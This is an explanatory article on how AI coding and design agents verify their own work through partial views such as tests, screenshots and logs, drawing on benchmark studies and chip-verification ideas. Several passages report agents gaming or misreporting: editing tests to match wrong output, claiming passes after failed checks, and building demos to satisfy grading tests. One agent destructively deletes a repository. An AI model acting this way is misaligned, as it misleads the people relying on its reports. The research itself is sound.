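# When AI agents check their own work through partial views: tests, screenshots, logs and the lessons of chip verification

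## What is a lossy view, and why do agents rely on one?

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work largely by itself. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, and reports back when it concludes that the work is finished. A language model makes the decisions, and a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the commands and returns the results to the model. Design agents work the same way on web pages, drawings or circuits. People often look at the result only at the end, so they rely heavily on the agent's self-checks, which are any checks it runs on its own work before declaring it finished.

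An agent checking its own work sees only a partial view of it, such as some test results, a screenshot of a page or the last lines of a log, and wrong work can look right in all of them. Chip designers have faced a similar problem for decades, because they cannot test a chip on every input or easily repair it after manufacture.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model stops requesting tools and ends the turn with a message to the user, such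 as "I added the file you asked for", but the loop itself does not guarantee that the message is true.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a web form where customers can change their delivery address. The agent writes the page and the server code behind it. To check the result, it opens the page in an automated browser, types an address and presses the button, and the harness returns a screenshot with a green "Saved" banner. The model takes this as success and reports that the form works. But the page shows the banner as soon as anyone presses the button, and a mistake in the server code keeps the new address from reaching the database.

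The state of this work is everything true of it: the code, the data, its behaviour on all inputs, and side effects such as the emails it sends. A view is what a checker sees of the state, such as the screenshot. A view is lossy when different states can look the same in it. The specification is the statement of what the work must do. Here, the database must hold the new address after the customer presses the button. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses "specification" for an ideal, the true requirements, rather than for a written document that may be flawed. The difference matters when an agent has misread the request.

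A check also needs an oracle, which supplies the expected result to compare with the outcome. For the address form, the oracle is the model's expectation that a working form shows "Saved". Staats and colleagues call an oracle sound for a test if every program it passes behaves correctly on that test. They add that oracles in practice are rarely sound, because an oracle that observes only some of the outputs or stored data will miss faults in the rest. A tester can check more than the screen, though. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, include the state of the database among the things a test may observe.

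A false pass occurs when a check accepts work that does not meet its requirements. Testers call this a false negative, because to them a "positive" is a defect found. imbus' *false negative result* gives the standard glossary's definition. Even a sound oracle prevents false passes only on the tests that somebody runs. The form may handle the one address in the test but fail on every address with an accent.

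### When a view settles a requirement

Database theory has an exact condition for when partial information is enough. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy*, give it in a form they credit to Nash, Segoufin and Vianu: a set of views determines the answer to a query if any two databases that agree on the views also agree on the answer. Put the state of the work in place of the database, and let the query R be the yes-or-no question of whether the work meets a requirement. Then:

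V settles R if and only if, for all states s and s′, V(s) = V(s′) implies R(s) = R(s′).

The screenshot fails this condition. Let s be a form that stores the address and s′ the broken one. Both produce the same picture, so V(s) = V(s′), but only s meets the requirement. Any judge who decides from the picture alone, whether a person or a model of any ability, receives the same input in both cases and must give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. A judge that tosses a coin may give different verdicts, but it accepts the broken form as often as the working one.

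A stronger model can still do better, because it may know that banners like this often appear too early and may query the database. But it is then judging from a different view, and it still can't detect the missing record from the screenshot alone.

The same holds for events over time. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call two whole executions of a program indistinguishable to an observer when they produce the same sequence of observations. For example, if a form sends a customer two confirmation emails instead of one but leaves the same page and database record, an observer who sees only the page and the record cannot detect the extra email.

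Most evidence is neither perfect nor worthless, and there is a version of the result for the cases in between. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study gates that admit or refuse the actions of an untrusted controller. Applied to accepting or rejecting work, their theorem reads

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the chance of accepting the work in the bad state, β the chance of rejecting it in the good state, and δ a measure of how differently the two states show up in the evidence. (δ is the total variation distance: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two states give to any event the checker could observe.) It runs from 0, when the evidence looks the same either way, to 1, when it always tells the states apart. For the screenshot δ is 0, so a judge who accepts the working form 95% of the time must accept the broken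 form at least 95% of the time as well. With δ at 0.5, the same judge would still accept the broken form at least 45% of the time.

Looking again in the same way does not help if every observation the agent is allowed to make would be identical in both states. Wan and colleagues point out that one can sometimes avoid the ambiguity instead of resolving it. A programmer can build the page so that the banner appears only after the database confirms the write, which rules out the bad state. Or the agent can take a step that is right in both states, such as setting the same address again, which does no harm if the first attempt worked. The remaining option is to widen the view. In *FullStack-Agent* (2026), a system for building and testing web applications, the judge of a page test also receives the database log entries written during that test and must decide whether they support the function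 shown on the screen.

An experiment with 15 open-weight models comes close to the form example. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve tasks that required changing something in a simulated system, such as booking a train or submitting a refund. The first attempt at the operation returned an ambiguous status like "pending". Each task had two versions, one in which the operation had taken effect and one in which it had not, and the reply was the same in both. With a clear reply, agents completed 70 of 180 runs. With the ambiguous one, they completed 67 of 180 if the first attempt had worked, but only 14 of 180 if it hadn't. Every task offered a way to look up the true state, so this loss of information was avoidable. But in 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply came up, the agent neither successfully looked up the affected records nor successfully retried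 the operation.

### Four ways to a false pass

*Model-driven Test Design* (Johnson-Matthews, 2024) lists the four conditions, taught in software-testing courses, that must hold for a fault to become visible. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must make the program's internal state wrong, the wrong state must spread to the output or final state, and the tester must observe an incorrect part of that output or state. This model rests on two further assumptions, that the tester correctly judges what they see and that the test concerns the version of the program being considered for acceptance. Neither is safe to assume of an agent. A false pass can therefore occur because the fault was never exercised, was exercised but not shown, or was shown but misjudged, or because the evidence concerns an earlier version of the work.

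An agent's tests can fail to trigger a fault because they check something close to the requirement instead of the requirement itself. For example, the agent might test the routine that formats an address but never submit the form. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes an internal routine for merging data that passes the agent's own test while the live service keeps using the old behaviour. Tests can also fail to trigger a fault when they run the right code on the wrong input, as with the accented addresses.

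The false "Saved" banner is an example of a fault that an agent triggers but can't see in its view. *LiveUIBench* (2026) records a real case in which a user asked an agent to give a wetland sensor's record medium priority. The interface reported an update to "Normal", its label for that level, but the stored value was low. Software can also make a value harder to check than to change. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), which examines how well applications suit agents, found that the mapping program QGIS has a command that sets a symbol's angle directly but no matching command to read it back.

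An agent can misjudge its work even when the view has no gaps. The model may overlook a small error message under the banner in the screenshot. The oracle may also be wrong. If the agent has misunderstood which of two addresses the customer may change, it will write a test that expects the wrong one to change, and the wrong code will pass.

Evidence goes stale when the work changes after the check. An agent runs its tests, sees them pass, tidies up one more function and then reports success based on the earlier results. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes tying every verdict to the exact version tested, so that a pass for one version never counts for another, however small the difference. Evidence can also go stale when the code stays the same. In one trial in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process broke a database again about once a second after any repair.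 In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was resolved after making a test write that succeeded in the brief gap before the fault came back.

These causes need different fixes. Better inputs can trigger a fault that the earlier ones missed, a wider view can show a fault that was hidden, and a fresh run replaces stale evidence. Judging the same evidence more carefully helps only when the agent misjudged it.

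### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often wrong work passes too. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / [P(pass | correct) × P(correct) + P(pass | wrong) × P(wrong)].

If an agent's work is correct 60% of the time, and a check passes 95% of correct work and 40% of wrong work, then 73 out of 100 pieces of work will pass. Of those, 57 are correct and 16 are wrong. Passing the check raises the chance that a piece of work is correct from 60% to 78%, but more than a fifth of the accepted work is still wrong.

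Nearly all the possible improvement comes from reducing the 40% of wrong work that passes. If the check passed every piece of correct work, the chance that passing work is correct would rise only to 79%. If it passed 10% of wrong work instead of 40%, that chance would be 93%. Task difficulty also matters. With the original check and an agent that is right only 30% of the time, passing work is correct about 50% of the time. If correct and wrong work look the same in a view, both pass equally often, and a pass doesn't change the probability that the work is correct. These numbers are invented, but real ones can be worse. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents extend programs in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests, which the agent never sees.

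### Why agents use partial views anyway

Most software has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a test suite checks only a sample and gives a partial view. Johnson-Matthews uses the example of a function that averages three whole numbers. If each number occupies 32 bits, there are 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, about 7.9 × 10²⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 2.5 trillion years.

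Agents also rely on partial views because each model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process at once, and the agent's prompt grows with every tool call. When the prompt passes a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute, as Bolin explains. Raw logs can overflow the window or make the useful line hard to find, so *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness summarise them for the model and keep the full version for later inspection. A log is already a partial view, and a summary can omit more. If the summary leaves out the line in which the database refused the write, the model can't see the failure any more than it could in the screenshot, unless it goes back to the full log.

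Time and money also limit how much an agent can check. Jarmak describes large companies whose builds and tests are too slow to run in full on every change. An agent that makes fifty edits in an hour cannot wait half a day for a full run after each one.

Partial checks are still worth running because a failure is often informative. In the worked example, 27 of the 100 pieces of work fail, and 24 of those are actually wrong. A failed run usually produces an error message, sometimes with the line number, and the agent can fix the fault and try again before anyone else sees it. This is why Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises engineers to always give the agent tests, a build or a screenshot comparison and let it iterate until the check passes.

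Agents do not always check their work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that their agents followed only 6.2–13.6% of editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. A standing instruction to run the work, inspect the output and fix what was wrong raised the average share of solved tasks by 3.3 percentage points on one coding benchmark and 3.9 on another. These gains probably understate the value of checking, since the agents already ran some checks without the instruction. In one task, an agent had looked at its output files and counted the rows but missed a rule about the direction of links in a graph. With the instruction, it went back to the rule, corrected the file and passed. In another, an agent deleted a repository to make room for one more test, lost the deployment script that was in it, and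 failed a task it would otherwise have passed.

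## How much does passing its own tests say about an agent's code?

In *FeatureArc*, 52.7% of the stages where the agents' own tests passed also passed the hidden tests. The agents got 50.4% of all stages right, so knowing that an agent's own tests passed raises the chance that its code is right by only about two percentage points. The overall rate matters because the same 52.7% would be strong evidence if the agents' work were nearly always wrong.

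### Two measurements

A team at Tencent built the benchmark from the histories of 53 software projects. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature that developers extended in stages, and there are 263 stages in total. For each stage, the agent gets a description of the new behaviour and a list of the names and error messages that the code must use. It writes the code, runs whatever tests it likes and declares the stage finished. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour. The agent never learns the result, and it starts the next stage from the code as it left it.

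Ten agents attempted the tasks. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Bayes' rule turns these rates into the two that matter:

P(pass | correct) = 0.738 × 0.527 / 0.504 ≈ 0.77

P(pass | wrong) = 0.738 × 0.473 / 0.496 ≈ 0.70

Here 70% of wrong work passed, compared with 40% in the previous section's invented example. Correct work passed only slightly more often, at 77%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 1.1 (0.77 / 0.70). A check that accepted everything would multiply them by 1. GPT-6 Astra's work was correct slightly less often in the stages where its tests passed (54.5%) than across all its stages (55.5%).

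Task difficulty could distort such averages, for example if agents tested hard stages more thoroughly than easy ones. So the team also compared agents at the same stage of the same task, using stages where some agents' last test run passed and others' failed. Averaged over 161 such stages, agents whose last run passed were right 52.9% of the time, and agents whose last run failed were right 47.9% of the time.

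The outcome of the previous stage, which the agent never learns, was far more informative. Agents got the next stage right 70.2% of the time after passing the hidden tests and 22.6% of the time after failing them. When the agent's own tests also passed, these rates were only slightly higher, at 71.3% and 24.5%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where it did notice, so agents had more trouble finding these errors than fixing them.

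Of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test run, the agent dismissed the failure in 321, saying that it had nothing to do with the change or had been there before. That is sometimes true, and an agent can easily check by running the same test on the code from before the change, but agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases. Still, 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing run passed the hidden tests, so the agents' own tests often failed on correct code.

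Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same pattern in work that was much better to begin with. They gave ten models chains of 20 requests drawn from 140 Python projects, with each request in a fresh conversation. Only 8.6% of 55,487 submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. Of the failures, 59% came after a passing run, and these rates together imply that about 61% of the correct submissions did too. Trusting the submissions that followed a passing run would have been right about 92% of the time, while trusting every submission would have been right 91% of the time. A user who saw only the first figure might well have concluded that the agent's tests were good.

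In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the code passed all the hidden tests for the new request and broke only earlier behaviour. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve and saw that the decorators had only just been added in the latest commit, which was its own work from an earlier conversation. It decided that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned the decorators, and two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed.

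### Are the hidden tests fair?

All these numbers depend on the hidden tests being correct, but hidden tests are also a partial view. One may check for something that isn't in the specification. In that case, the agent's tests would be correct to pass the code, and the error would be in the benchmark. Enough such errors would make any self-check look useless.

FeatureArc had 239 stages, none right after a failed stage, in which the agent's tests addressed every acceptance criterion and passed but the hidden tests failed. The first author drew 60 of these at random and identified the first expectation that the code violated in each. A specification stated 34 of these expectations outright, 12 followed from the specifications, and 14 followed from the code that the agent started with, so all 60 had some basis in material the agent could read. The last 14 are the most debatable, although programmers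 also have to infer a project's conventions from its code. The reviewer was not independent, having helped make the benchmark. The team had also already dropped seven candidate tasks for defects, and a benchmark without that screening could have more hidden tests that check for things the agent had no way to know.

In 18.1% of failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code, often because a name was missing or a function took the wrong kind of input. The current specification gave 44.1% of the missing names, and an earlier one gave another 30.5%. An agent's own tests won't catch a wrong name, because they call the function by whatever name the agent chose. Other programs that rely on the agreed name would also break.

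Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests were less reliable. A model that reran the disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to the hidden test, usually because the test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. Cuadron and Gupta also cite an OpenAI audit from July 2026 that classified about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as broken. Even allowing for unfair hidden tests, the agents' own tests were a weak guide to correctness. If all 795 unfair verdicts fell on submissions that had passed their own tests, which is the assumption most favorable to the agents, about 51% of the wrong submissions would still have passed their own tests, compared with 62% of the correct ones.

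Hidden tests can also pass work that is wrong. In 273 runs of FeatureArc, the last stage passed its own hidden tests, but in 69 of these the finished code failed a wider set of tests covering the whole feature. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports on agents that had to deliver a software library and could use the grading tests while they worked. They put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. A hidden-test score can therefore overstate or understate how much work is correct.

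### How the wrong code gets through

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives the best description of what is wrong with agents' tests. It examines finite element analysis software, which engineers use to calculate how a part bends or vibrates. The software divides the part into a mesh of small elements and solves equations for all of them together. Its output is a long list of numbers, and wrong numbers can look as plausible as right ones.

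Six models wrote such programs, ran them, tested them and submitted them. The researchers collected all 249 submissions that were complete but wrong. Three language models labelled the weaknesses in each agent's checks, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where the three disagreed. A submission could have several weaknesses.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
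| Tested too few kinds of case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D vibration program only on a perfect unit cube. The program failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted its program because a matrix was symmetric and a few other basic properties held. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Repeated the code's mistake in the test | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and calculated the expected results from the same misreading. |
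| Changed the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a strain calculation after its tests passed. The new version gave negative values for a total that can only grow. |
| Used checks too loose to fail | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

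The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 55% of the submissions. On a perfect cube, a mistake in how the program accounts for an element's shape can cancel out, so a wrong program gives the same answers as a right one. A symmetric matrix is also weak evidence, because many wrong programs produce one. Both weaknesses are easy to fix by testing on less regular shapes and comparing the results with known numbers.

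A test that repeats the code's mistake is harder to fix. If Kimi K3 had written a hundred more tests of its material parameter, the wrong code would have passed them all, because each expected value would have come from the same misreading. This kind of error also appeared in FeatureArc. Of the 239 stages where wrong code had passed tests aimed at every criterion, 54.4% failed because of wrong logic or a misread specification.

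The table shows what agents had failed to check when they submitted wrong work. Hamdi and colleagues did not label the correct submissions, whose tests may have been just as narrow, so the shares cannot be used to work out how much more often such gaps occur when the work is wrong.

FeatureArc has some evidence on that point, because it labelled the agent's checks in all stages. When the checks exercised every acceptance criterion, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. The gap was about as large between agents at the same stage (50.4% against 38.5%), which is more than twice the five-point difference between passing and failing test runs. What the tests covered is therefore a better guide to whether to trust an agent's work than whether they passed, although 45% of the stages with the broader checks still failed the hidden tests.

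### Good coders are not always good testers

Hamdi and colleagues also measured coding and testing separately. Fifteen models wrote the engineering functions in one set of trials and tests for those functions in another, each time in a single reply and without running any code. A test counted as good only if it accepted the correct program and rejected every faulty version the researchers prepared.

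Claude Fable 5.1 was the best coder, with 87.1% of its functions correct, but only 49.9% of its tests were good. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on functions and 82.6% on tests. GPT-5.6 Luna got 54.1% of the functions right but came third in testing, with 74.3%. The models therefore rank differently in coding and testing. Equal scores don't mean a model is equally good at both, because the two scales measure different things.

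The gap between coding and testing ability was widest on individual tasks. Given some helper functions, Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program for bending plates in all five attempts, but none of its tests for that program were good. GPT-6 Astra never got the formulas for how a certain triangular element deforms right, though all its tests for them were good. The best coder is therefore not necessarily the best model for checking code. The researchers got their best results by giving coding and testing to two separate agents.

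These scores probably overstate how well the models test code, because the prompt told them what each test had to check. An agent must usually decide that for itself, and testing too few kinds of case was the most common weakness in the table above. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) gave agents written requirements to write tests from, and planted faults in the code to see whether the tests caught them. The setup that most often produced a passing test did so for 82.8% of the requirements, but its test caught every planted fault for only 33.8%. Of the tests that missed at least one planted fault, 77.9% ran code containing such a fault and still passed.

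Other results are more favorable to agents. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests from three coding agents with tests written by people. On average, the agents' tests caught 8.3 percentage points more of the planted faults. Claude's caught 75.2%, the human tests 56.6% and Codex's 54.6%. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent looked for inputs that would expose faulty programs that had passed all of a programming problem's sample tests. With up to 50 inputs per problem, it caught about 95% of the faulty programs, against 81% for the best of the older methods.

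So agents can write tests that find faults, which seems at odds with the results from FeatureArc and from Cuadron and Gupta. The likely explanation is that those tests found faults the agent had not just made itself. Some were planted in code that otherwise worked, and others were in programs from earlier attempts by a range of models. An agent testing code it has just written carries over into the tests whatever it misunderstood while writing the code. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed those tests in only 30–56% of cases. The models evidently often misread the specification even before writing any code, although some of these tests may have required details that the specification left open.

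### What a number of passed tests can prove

Agents often report a count, such as "all 47 tests pass". Under the right conditions, a count like this does put a limit on how often the software fails. Suppose the software fails on a share p of real uses. The chance that n uses drawn at random all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long run of successes would be very unlikely. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

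p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n successes and no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 successes the limit is 1%. Showing that software fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take 30,000 successes.

FeatureArc's review of disputed expectations uses the rule properly. The reviewer drew 60 of the 239 cases at random and found that every one had a basis in what the agent could read. If those judgments were correct, probably fewer than 5% of the 239 lack such a basis.

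An agent's tests are rarely a random sample, because the agent picks them itself. Suppose the address form from the previous section fails on every address with an accent, and 2% of customers have one. A random sample of 300 customers would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one such address. If the agent instead makes up 300 addresses without accents, all 300 tests will pass, but the form will still fail for 2% of customers. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol could have run a million tests on its unit cube without learning anything about distorted meshes.

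The rule also requires the verdict on each test to be correct, which rules out tests that share the code's mistake. Finally, the code must not change in response to the tests. If an agent fixes a failure and reruns the same tests until they pass, it has fitted the code to those tests, so they no longer count as fresh draws.

Deliberately chosen tests are still better than random ones at finding faults. A tester who suspects that accented letters cause trouble can check with one address, while a random sample might need a hundred addresses to include one with an accent. But if the hand-picked tests all pass, no formula can convert the number of tests into a failure rate.

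Continuing to test in the same way doesn't help much either. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue et al., 2026) tracked what agents did after a project's existing tests first passed on their changes. One open model, Qwen3.6-27B, then ran 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In one harness, this accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them the agent then submitted exactly the code it already had. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the existing tests had passed, even though a pass should mean more when the agent didn't write the tests. About 30% of all Qwen3.6-27B's runs in that harness never produced a correct version, so it's unclear how much information the pass added.

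### Where self-testing does help

Agents should still test their code. Hamdi and colleagues compared six models writing code in a single reply with the same models working as agents that could run their code and revise it. They used two harnesses, a minimal one of their own called SimpleAgent and a general-purpose one called OpenHands. With SimpleAgent, all six models improved, and their average share of correct programs rose from 59% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, from 32.9% to 65.9%. On one task, simulating waves in an elastic bar, it failed all five times when it couldn't run its code and succeeded all five times when it could.

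With OpenHands the average rose only to 63%. Across the 102 pairings of a model with one of the 17 tasks, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41 and lowered it in 12, while OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. Some of the losses happened because the model ran out of budget. Kimi K3 solved one task five times out of five in a single reply, but with OpenHands it used up its text allowance all five times without submitting anything. Budget does not explain all the losses, though, because GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on a 3D vibration task even though it finished and submitted every time.

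Running code made most of the models more consistent too. With SimpleAgent, the chance that all three of three attempts would be correct rose for every model except GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash it rose from 14.1% to 53.5%. For Luna, the chance that at least one of three attempts would be correct rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, while the chance that all three would be correct stayed at about 38%. That helps a user who has some other way to recognise the correct attempt. A user who runs Luna only once gains less, because its share of correct programs rose only from 54.1% to 57.6%.

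Testing improves an agent's work a lot, even though a pass is little evidence that the work is right. An agent that keeps working until its tests pass removes only the faults those tests can catch, so nearly everything it hands over passes, right or wrong. SimpleAgent accepted a submission only if the last program the agent had run finished without an error. Of the 501 submissions that met this rule, 146 (29%) were wrong. In FeatureArc, Gemini 3.8 Flash ended 97.3% of its stages on a passing test run. It was right in 49.6% of those stages, compared with 49.4% of all its stages.

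## What do screenshots and rendered drawings leave out?

Agents that build web pages and apps often check them by looking at screenshots. A screenshot records the pixels in one window, at one size and one moment. It leaves out the program's stored data, the parts of the page outside the window, and what would happen if someone pressed a button. Drawings of circuits and machine parts have similar gaps.

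### Controls that look right and do nothing

An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The agent delivered an editor for levels and characters, along with a play mode. In play mode, the characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input. The code linking them to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. A working game waiting for the player's first move would look the same.

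*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents deliver controls that don't work. Agents received designs for ten web apps and eight Android apps. Each design included an image of every page, a file giving the position of every element, and a written description. The agent had to build a working app with its own server and database. People had marked 8,487 buttons, links, input boxes and other controls on the designs and recorded what each control should do. A test program then looked for the controls in the finished app and operated them. It gave one score from 0 to 1 for whether a control was present and in the right place, and another for whether it did what it should.

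Across 14 systems, each pairing a model with a harness, the web apps averaged 0.64 for placement and 0.54 for behaviour. The two scales measure different things, so the rankings are easier to interpret than the gap between the averages. GPT-6 Astra ranked first for placement but tenth for behaviour, and Grok 4.6 ranked first for behaviour. A user who compared screenshots with the designs might well have preferred GPT-6 Astra's apps, even though more of Grok 4.6's apps worked.

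In an audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the web apps had at least one control that did not respond at all. The average web app had about 325 marked controls, so even a failure rate of around 1% per control would produce a similar figure, but the average behaviour score shows that failures were much more common.

At first, the test program tested a link by checking whether the web address changed. On a sample of 24 controls, its results matched human raters' judgments only 50% of the time. Some pages change their content without changing the address, and others change the address but show a fallback page. Checking the page's content instead raised agreement to 88%.

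### Data, screen size, scrolling and timing

A screenshot looks the same whether an app reads its data from a database or has it written directly into the screens. In the Android tasks, Guo and colleagues told agents to take names and prices from the database. In 2.9% of the deliveries whose servers the researchers evaluated, the database could not start because the agent had supplied an empty folder in place of the script that sets it up. Screenshots would still have looked fine if the agent took them on a machine where the database already existed.

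Guo and colleagues also warned agents about differences in screen width, elements that land off the screen, and pages that never finish loading. One screenshot could miss any of these. The phone designs ranged from 360 to 430 units in width. Suppose an agent builds a checkout page for the widest phone and takes its screenshot at that width. On the narrowest phone, part of the "Pay" button may lie beyond the right edge. On a long page, the button may be below the part in the screenshot, with a banner covering it. And if the agent takes the screenshot half a second after opening the page, it may see a loading symbol but can't tell whether the page will ever finish loading. A screenshot taken ten seconds later would show whether the page had loaded by then, but not how long it took.

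The agent can solve these three problems by capturing the page at several widths, after scrolling to the bottom, and again after a wait. But more pictures of an untouched page would not have revealed the fault in the video game or the prices that the agent had hard-coded. To find those faults, the agent has to press something or change a stored value and then look again.

### Dialogs that the browser draws itself

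A screenshot can also leave out something that a person at the same screen would see. For example, a web page can ask the browser to show a message box, called an alert, or a box that asks the user to confirm a deletion, and the browser draws these outside the page. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Claude built a copy of the claude.ai chat site and tested it through Puppeteer, a program for controlling a browser. Claude could not see alerts through Puppeteer, and the features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic gives no figures, but one would expect this from an agent that fixes the faults it can see.

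A better tool can remove this blind spot without any change to the model. *superpowers-chrome v2.1.0* (Claude, 2026) describes an update that Claude wrote, at a developer's request, for a tool that lets agents control the Chrome browser. Before the update, an alert that opened with the page made every later action time out until a person closed the alert. Now the agent receives the alert's text and a list of its buttons, and must choose one before it can continue using the page. Chrome notifies outside programs when a page opens an alert but not when a page asks to use the camera, so the tool adds a script to each page that intercepts such requests before Chrome shows its own box.

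An early version of this update passed its tests against a real browser, but the tool still timed out when Claude used it in the normal way to read a page with an open alert. Only 4 of the 29 functions that act on a page had the new protection, and the tests happened to use one of those four.

### Detail lost when the image shrinks

Models accept images only up to a certain size, and the software around them may shrink larger ones without notice. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gave the limit as 1.15 million pixels for the Claude 4.6 models and 3.75 million for Opus 4.7. A 4K screen has 8.3 million. When a 4K screenshot is shrunk to 1280 by 720, a checkbox 16 pixels wide becomes about 5 pixels wide. Its area falls from 256 pixels to about 28, which have to show both the border and the tick.

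Anthropic gives this example to explain why models click in the wrong place. An agent checking whether the box is ticked must rely on the same 28 pixels. Claude models can zoom in on one region of the screen to recover the detail, but only if the agent detects that it may need a closer look.

### Agents that never looked

Agents also skip images that contain useful information. Guo and colleagues instructed their agents to study the design image, the position file and the description before writing each page, and then to audit the page against all three. The agent never opened a design image in 44.5% of runs, and it skipped the page-by-page audit in 73.0%.

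The 44.5% refers to images of the intended design, not screenshots of the finished app. An agent that never opened the design could still take a screenshot of its own work, but it could compare that screenshot only with the description and the position file. In 20.9% of runs, the agent never read the position file either.

Codex supports image input, but its agents left the design images unopened in 71.1% of runs, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. Agents were better at following instructions about which software framework to use. When a run prescribed one, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it 88.3% of the time.

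Many of the checks that agents ran were inadequate. Guo and colleagues classed verification as incomplete in 27.2% of runs. In 8.3%, the agent claimed a pass after a check failed. In one of these cases, the check had stopped early because a program was missing.

It is unclear how much the design images would have helped. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 with and without them. Adding the images to the written description changed the combined score for placement and behaviour by only 0.007, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.092 to 0.107, so the images could still have given a useful gain. If agents often left the images unopened, the comparison is also weak evidence of what they would have gained by looking.

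If an agent never looks at its work, a harness could reject the page until the agent has opened the design image and a screenshot of the result. An agent whose screenshots leave out alerts needs a different remedy, because opening them wouldn't show it the alerts.

### A circuit drawing and its connections

A schematic is a drawing of a circuit's components and the wires between their pins. Design software turns it into a netlist, which lists which pins are connected to each other. The circuit board follows the netlist, so an error there reaches the board even if the drawing looks right.

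A wire in the drawing may stop so close to a pin that they seem to touch at normal magnification, though the netlist contains no connection. Or one page may label a power supply "3V3" and another "3.3V", which a reader would take for the same supply but the software treats as two. An agent that checked only the picture would probably accept both mistakes. The netlist shows them because it determines which pins connect.

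It doesn't show whether those pins should be connected. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of automatic check that design software offers, and their limits. Electrical rule checks look for structural faults such as loose pins and short circuits. Layout rule checks measure the physical board, including the width of its copper tracks and the gaps between them. An electrical check can confirm that a chip's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the right circuit. That information is in the datasheet, a document of up to several hundred pages in which the manufacturer specifies what each pin does and what voltages it tolerates. A 3.3-volt signal on a pin made for 1.8 volts can destroy the chip, and the netlist alone doesn't show this mismatch. If the error reaches manufacture, a new version of the board typically costs tens of thousands of dollars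 and takes weeks to months.

DRCY is a commercial tool that uses language models to make this comparison from the design file and the netlist. One agent sorts the components into functional groups, such as a voltage regulator and its supporting parts. Others find the datasheets and extract each pin's functions and limits. Several copies of a review agent then check each pin in a group against the datasheet. Another agent reconciles their verdicts and rechecks any problem that only one copy reported. A ten-page schematic usually takes less than 20 minutes.

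Dumont and colleagues work for AllSpice, which sells DRCY. They report that large hardware companies use it, but they don't say how many errors it finds or how many false alarms it raises. All copies of the review agent read the same extracted datasheet, so a mistake in the extraction could mislead them all.

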